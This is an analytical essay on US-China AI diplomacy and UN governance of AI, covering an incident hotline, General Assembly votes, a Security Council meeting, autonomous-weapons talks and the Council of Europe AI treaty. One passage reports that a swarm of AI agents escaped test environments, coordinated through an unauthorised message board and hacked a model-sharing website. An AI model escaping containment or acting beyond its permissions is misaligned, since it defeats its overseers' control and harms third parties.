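The hotline between Washington and Moscow did not ensure that leaders told each other the truth. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter complained that Leonid Brezhnev had used it to give him a false account of the invasion. The hotline also did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 by 1986.

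It is harder to judge whether the hotline led to treaties. The superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks after the memorandum, but they had been negotiating it since 1958, and fear after the Cuban crisis helped to produce both. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is stronger evidence. It required each side to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It also covered unidentified objects on warning radars and some planned missile launches, and it specified that urgent messages should go through the hotline. The two governments therefore agreed on which incidents to report eight years after they set up the hotline.

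An AI channel would be harder to use than the hotline was, because private companies run most advanced AI, whereas the two governments owned the nuclear weapons. A company would have to notice that something had gone wrong and tell its government, which would have to decide whether to admit it to a rival. The admission might reveal a secret model or a weakness in one.

The explanation is also harder to check than it was in 1967, when Soviet radar operators could see which way the American planes flew. Suppose that a Chinese AI agent damages an American power grid, and Beijing says the agent acted on its own. If this is true, the message could prevent a war, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The channel would therefore need the kind of joint review that IAPS recommends, with some access to logs. Otherwise, each side will discount what it hears when the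 stakes are highest.

Beijing has also tended to close lines of communication when relations worsen. It suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023 its defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. IAPS argues that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something from them. The incident channel is narrow enough, but the two countries have not yet shown that they will meet regularly.

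### Cooperation, or a safer race

The case that rivalry is turning into cooperation rests mostly on how far both governments moved in 2026. The US administration had shown no interest in the Biden-era dialogue, but it revived the talks within weeks of a frightening new model, raised them to cabinet level and discussed AI at three summits in seven months. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing went ahead anyway, though it has broken off talks over less. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who sees the September results as an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents. The public record may also understate progress. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained privately over the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years, and outsiders in 1964 would have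 seen little sign that they would write it together.

The steps so far could be called crisis management, because a government determined to win the AI race could also take every one of them. Such a government would still want to keep its models from terrorists and avoid an accidental war caused by a software fault. Bessent himself insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

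Crisis management might even make restraint harder. In the stag hunt described earlier, the chance of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 20 is 12% if one state races and 15% if both do. Suppose a good incident channel halves these figures. If both race, each state's expected payoff rises from −2 to 1 − (0.075 × 20) = −0.5. But a state that races alone now expects 5 − (0.06 × 20) = 3.8, which is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. The lower risk therefore gives each state a reason to race even if the other holds back, making the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

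It is generous to assume that a channel would halve the danger, since it can prevent misunderstandings but can't stop a company from losing control of its own system. An honest exchange of incident reports could also convince both governments that the danger is greater than they thought. The channel is worth having either way, because the two countries are already racing.

For now, crisis management fits the record better. Neither government has accepted a limit that requires it to give something up. Accepting even a small one would be the clearest sign of a change. Advance notice of major training runs would be enough, as would a visit by Chinese experts to watch an American safety test, with a return visit by American experts to Beijing.

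Neither government has publicly proposed a cap on computing power, a pause, inspections of data centres or a shared list of forbidden systems. Company executives have gone further. Roytburg reports that in September Dario Amodei suggested that all countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and then develop ways to verify each other's promises.

Neither government has proposed the joint UN resolution on AGI that Glenn asked for in 2023. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but neither resolution called for a convention. Beijing wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, so it might be open to the idea in principle. Washington now has a working channel to Beijing, and Kratsios's warning suggests it wants to keep that channel outside the UN.

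## What votes and debates at the United Nations show

Glenn's plan needs votes in the General Assembly as well as a deal between the United States and China. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a fairly mild text on AI and development by only 79 votes to 57. No government seems to have asked the Assembly to start talks on AGI, so these decisions are indirect but useful evidence of which governments would let the UN write rules for AI, and what they would want in return.

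| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | Led |
| July 2024 | Access to AI for poorer countries | No vote | Co-sponsored |
| August 2025 | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | No vote | Let it pass |
| November 2025 | Military AI (committee) | 166–5–5 | Against |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command (committee) | 118–9–44 | Against |
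| February 2026 | The panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 | Against |
| November 2026 | AI governance and development (committee) | 79–57–47 | Against |

### Two resolutions nobody opposed

The United States led the first resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and China was one of them. In July, with American support, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led text on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* repeats the Associated Press's view that the two rivals were cooperating on important first steps.

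Cooperating on the American and Chinese resolutions required little of either country. Neither resolution is binding. In the American one, states agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, respect human rights and spread the benefits. In the Chinese one, they agreed to help each other with training and technology. Neither contains a limit that an inspector could check, and the American one leaves out military AI. A government racing towards AGI could support both and carry on as before.

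That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding promises about technology, as part of a wider Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

Both ideas came from an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. It had examined seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the body's seven proposals, which also included a global fund, an exchange for technical standards and an AI office within the UN Secretariat. The advisers did not recommend an international AI agency, but they thought one might become necessary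 if the risks grew.

### A panel that gives no advice

The Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union welcomed the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean giving up its main demands for help with building AI skills and a real part in the decisions.

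The United States did not force a vote on the AI panel that morning, though it could have. It did force one on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. So in the summer of 2025 the Trump administration seems to have found the AI panel tolerable, or at least not worth opposing.

Six months later, the United States reversed its position. On 12 February 2026, it voted against the panel's 40 members, whom Guterres had nominated, and only Paraguay joined it (AP (2026)). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to an AP report carried by The Republic. She said the United States would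 work with like-minded countries instead.

The panel was an odd target for this complaint, because it can't dictate anything. It assesses evidence and may not recommend policies. When it presented its preliminary report just before the first dialogue, a reporter asked why it had not called for an international body to test new models before release. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage its scientific credibility, according to a United Nations transcript of the briefing. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, hoped that this restraint would make the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

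The report was still fairly blunt. Ressa said its main findings were that progress is accelerating, power is concentrating in a few companies and countries, and human control is not guaranteed. She described the text as the minimum that 40 people from 37 countries could all accept, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Two of the members are from China, so the report is some evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a description of the danger. The members spoke as individuals, as did those of Glenn's own expert panel.

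The panel also wrote its report quickly by UN standards, in about six weeks. But the report's figures only went up to May, and in July Ressa said that May already felt like a while ago.

### Geneva, July 2026

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,000 people came, and the chairs had received over 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. When a reporter asked what concrete result to expect, the chairs promised a summary of the discussion. A second meeting, in New York in 2027, will start from that summary and the panel's report, and member states are supposed to reach "common understandings" there. The chairs also announced a website where countries and companies can share existing projects.

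A reporter asked what frightened the organisers most. Annalena Baerbock, the German president of the Assembly at the time, said she feared governments would be too slow to protect children. The Estonian chair agreed and talked about bias, intimidation and sexual abuse. Neither mentioned losing control of AI, though Baerbock had stressed earlier how much power comes with intelligence.

This is a reasonable order of priorities for most governments. AI-made sexual images of real girls already exist, and Baerbock pointed out that India had quickly got one company to switch off such a feature by threatening to shut it out of the market. A minister in a small country can do very little about the possibility of an uncontrolled AGI. But the answers support Bengio's complaint, as Glenn reports it, that most members of the scientific panel cared more about present harms.

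Baerbock also said that nobody needs to wait for a structure that all 193 states accept, because progress on climate and human rights had always depended on groups of countries from different regions going first.

### September 2026

In the General Assembly's annual general debate that autumn, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) adds that AI came up more often than climate change or human rights. The same report spells out AI as "artificial general intelligence", which may only be a slip, but it shows how loosely people use terms that a convention would have to define.

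The count measures little beyond attention. A president who asks for cheaper access to chatbots adds as much to the total as one who wants superintelligence banned. Donald Trump would have been counted too, although Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that he used that phrase in the week of his own speech to the Assembly. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that this put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

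On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control. It had discussed AI before, including at a meeting the United States convened in December 2024. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it spreads expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that people can weaponize.

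Just before the session, the scientific panel had also described a recent example, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists this among the events that led up to the meeting.

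The company leaders asked for more than the two leading governments did. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei wanted ways for states to verify each other's promises. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an incident and agreements on making AI safe by design (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

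Michael Kratsios responded for the United States by warning against any drift towards global governance. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance.

What China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said was more specific than that, and a good deal of it was aimed at Washington. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his statement, he makes these points:

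- Every country has the right to choose its own AI technology and suppliers. Exclusive "small circles" and pressure to take sides hold back progress and split technical standards.
- Governments should improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with the risks of AI, and stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it.
- In military uses, states should be cautious, avoid an arms race and keep the final decision in human hands.
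- AI belongs to all humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people.
- The UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with a bigger say for developing countries, and states should soon form a global framework that has broad support.

Fu also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, has now been set up in Shanghai, and invited more countries to join.

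The call for a global framework is the closest that either government has come to Glenn's idea. But Xinhua's report contains nothing about AGI, a treaty or any limit on what Chinese companies may build, so the framework could be another set of principles. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) aptly describes China as "not opposed" to oversight within the UN. China can easily hold that position while the United States is certain to block such oversight, and it has not had to decide what it would accept if Washington agreed.

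Fu returned to the Council on 24 November, eight days after the United States announced its new chip rule. This time he warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). If Beijing ever negotiates a convention, it will almost certainly try to have it cover the chip controls.

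Some smaller countries went further than either power. Mills reports that Finland and Norway led a September declaration in which 22 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems before release. The signatories also suggested that a new agency might one day oversee AI much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear facilities. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not join the declaration.

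### The vote of 79 to 57

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, voted on a Russian draft about governing AI. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and supports the panel and the dialogue. It leaves out military uses and does not mention a convention on AGI among its aims. Even if every state had voted for it, it would not have required companies to change anything.

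EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives the reasons that delegates offered:

| Delegation | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | It departs from an earlier commitment and prejudges a separate UN process |
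| United Kingdom | Against | It lacks consensus |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Russia | For | It creates no duplicate processes |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules |
| Mexico | For | But states must respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Nobody has secured money for poorer countries to attend the next dialogue |

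The separate process is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. If so, the European complaint is that Russia was trying to settle part of that review in advance. But Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that the text had the support of states that want a digital future without the "diktat" of a few countries and corporations (Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster).

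Mills calls this the deepest split over AI that the UN has recorded, which may be true of texts on civilian AI. Mills also treats it as part of a Chinese push for UN-centred rules, but that claim is weaker because Mills doesn't report how China voted, and Russia wrote the draft.

In February, two states voted against a UN panel on AI. Nine months later, 57 voted against a Russian draft that supported the same panel. European governments mostly objected to the draft itself, and perhaps to Russia as its author, rather than to the UN's involvement, while the United States objects to the UN's work on AI as a whole. Norway is the clearest example of the difference, having voted against the draft two months after helping to lead the call for mandatory testing.

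The American vote is also less significant than it seems, because the administration was never likely to support a Russian resolution on AI. The committee dealt with 13 texts that day and put 12 of them to a vote. One, on sand and dust storms, passed by 179 votes to 3, and the United States said it could not support it because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. The text will probably pass, because the Assembly normally repeats committee votes, as one of its chairs explained in a United Nations transcript. The 79 votes were 58% of those cast for or against. This is enough for an ordinary resolution, but the UN Charter requires two thirds for recommendations on peace and security, and opponents of an AGI convention could easily argue that the higher threshold applies.

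### A close vote can still lead to a treaty

In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime. This was another Russian proposal that the United States and the European Union opposed. Western governments then joined the talks, partly to stop Russia and China from writing the text alone. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. More than sixty states, including China and many European countries, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

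The cybercrime treaty shows that a divided Assembly can start negotiations, and that opponents may find it safer to take part than to stay away. It is probably the best precedent for starting negotiations on AGI without American support. But the cybercrime resolution included a mandate to draft a treaty, and none of the AI texts does. Producing the treaty's wording also took five years, and many human rights groups object that governments could use it to pursue critics.

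The Assembly can also finish a treaty over the objections of the states whose participation matters most. In 2016 it voted 113 to 35 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the text in July 2017, after a few weeks of formal talks, and the treaty entered into force in 2021. The nuclear powers had no veto in the Assembly, but none of them has joined the treaty, so it does not bind them.

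A majority of states could therefore adopt an AGI convention fairly quickly. It might shift what people regard as acceptable, as supporters of the nuclear ban hope their treaty will, but it would not change what the leading developers do.

### What most members want first

The Group of 77 has more than two thirds of the Assembly's members, so no convention can get a large majority without it. Its members don't always vote as a bloc, as Zambia's abstention shows. But they have asked for the same few things in nearly every debate, above all money, training, access to AI and a say in decisions that others now make.

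This matters for safety. Ressa told reporters that the United States alone has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. A government without a large data centre might reasonably see limits on advanced AI as a way to keep its country behind, much as Brazil saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. China has understood this better than the United States has. In May 2026 Fu Cong addressed a group of states that meets specifically to discuss help with AI skills (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). China gains goodwill from such meetings without accepting any restraint.

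These demands could also help a convention. Poorer states have votes but no AGI projects, so limits on AGI would have little direct effect on them. If the treaty came with computing power, training and a fund, many of them would have a good reason to support it. Guterres has been working on a global fund for AI, although Baerbock said in July that she could not yet name an amount. The money would have to come from within the countries that build AGI, so the fund would also depend on Washington and Beijing.

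The United States objects to global governance partly because each state has one vote in the Assembly, so governments that censor and spy on their own people could help write rules for American companies. The November draft gives this worry some support. According to Kommersant, it includes a paragraph on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and North Korea co-sponsored it. Washington also believes that it leads in AI and that international rules would slow it down. That belief is a better reason to reject limits on everyone's civilian AI than to reject a scientific panel with no power over anyone.

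### The gap between civilian and military AI

The American resolution of 2024, the Compact's promises on AI, the scientific panel, the dialogue and the Russian draft all leave out military uses. States discuss those in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. This separation has made agreement easier, because states didn't have to consult their armed forces about texts on schools and hospitals.

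AGI does not fit the UN's separation of civilian and military AI, because the same model could plan both hospital budgets and cyberattacks. A convention drafted on the civilian side would exempt any AI that armed forces run, and one drafted on the military side would miss most of what the leading companies do. The sponsors would need a mandate that covers both, which no AI text at the UN has had yet.

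American opposition also goes back further on military AI. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and a second on AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Under the second resolution, states must keep human control over their nuclear weapons until they eliminate them completely. Nine states opposed it, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and North Korea, according to a United Nations press release.

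The United States probably voted against the resolution because nuclear powers dislike any text that refers to giving up their arsenals or lets other states tell them how to run their command systems. A year earlier, it had agreed with China that humans should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The vote is therefore little evidence of whether the United States would accept a commitment to human control, though it is strong evidence that it would not accept one from the General Assembly.

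### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person deciding each time, are the closest test of whether the UN can limit a kind of AI. Governments first met to discuss them in Geneva in May 2014, under a 1980 treaty on particularly cruel weapons. They set up a formal group of experts, which began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Governments most recently told the group to write the "elements" of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be a treaty.

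The group works by consensus, so any government can block a decision. Russia has argued that existing law is enough, and the United States has generally preferred voluntary principles. Many other states want a ban, as does Guterres, who in September 2025 renewed his call for a binding treaty by 2026 (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). With less than a month of 2026 left, there appears to be no such treaty.

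Definitions have been a large part of the problem. China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that have all five of these features: they are lethal, work without any human involvement, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone with an off switch falls outside the definition, so China can back a ban and keep developing nearly everything it is interested in. Something similar could easily happen with AGI. A government might agree to prohibit systems that rewrite their own code, escape all human control and set their own goals, while saying that its companies have never intended to build such systems.

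The General Assembly has tried to advance the talks. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution that called on the group to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and only five voted against, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution got almost twice as many votes as the Russian draft did a year later. This support has not been enough, because the opponents include states that make the weapons.

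In some ways these weapons are an easier subject than AGI. They are simpler to describe, and wars in Ukraine and elsewhere have shown what drones can do. Yet after twelve years the talks still haven't moved on to negotiating a treaty, while Glenn's three-year timetable would have to cover every step up to a working agency.

The prospects for a treaty may be better for AGI in one respect. Armies expect to use autonomous weapons against their enemies, but nobody expects to benefit from an AGI that its own makers can't control. If governments come to believe they would get an AGI like that, they will have a common interest that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have always lacked. Supporters of a weapons ban have considered leaving those talks, which require consensus, and drafting a treaty among willing states. Campaigners did this for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and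 China never joined the treaty.

### A treaty reached outside the UN

One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. It covers AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to negotiate the treaty, while China took no part in it. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, although Mills reports that the United States did not sign. Signing alone committed the United States to very little.

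The negotiators needed only about two years, partly because most of them were democracies that already shared a human rights treaty or something like it. The parties must assess the risks AI poses to people's rights, give those people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. Each party can decide how to apply these duties to private companies.

The negotiators also reached agreement by limiting what the convention covers. It excludes national defence, and the parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly exempts research and development until someone makes the system available for use or tests it in a way that could affect people's rights. This exemption is sensible for AI that sorts job applications, but for AGI it covers the stage that worries Glenn most, when a developer is still training the system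 and has not yet released it.
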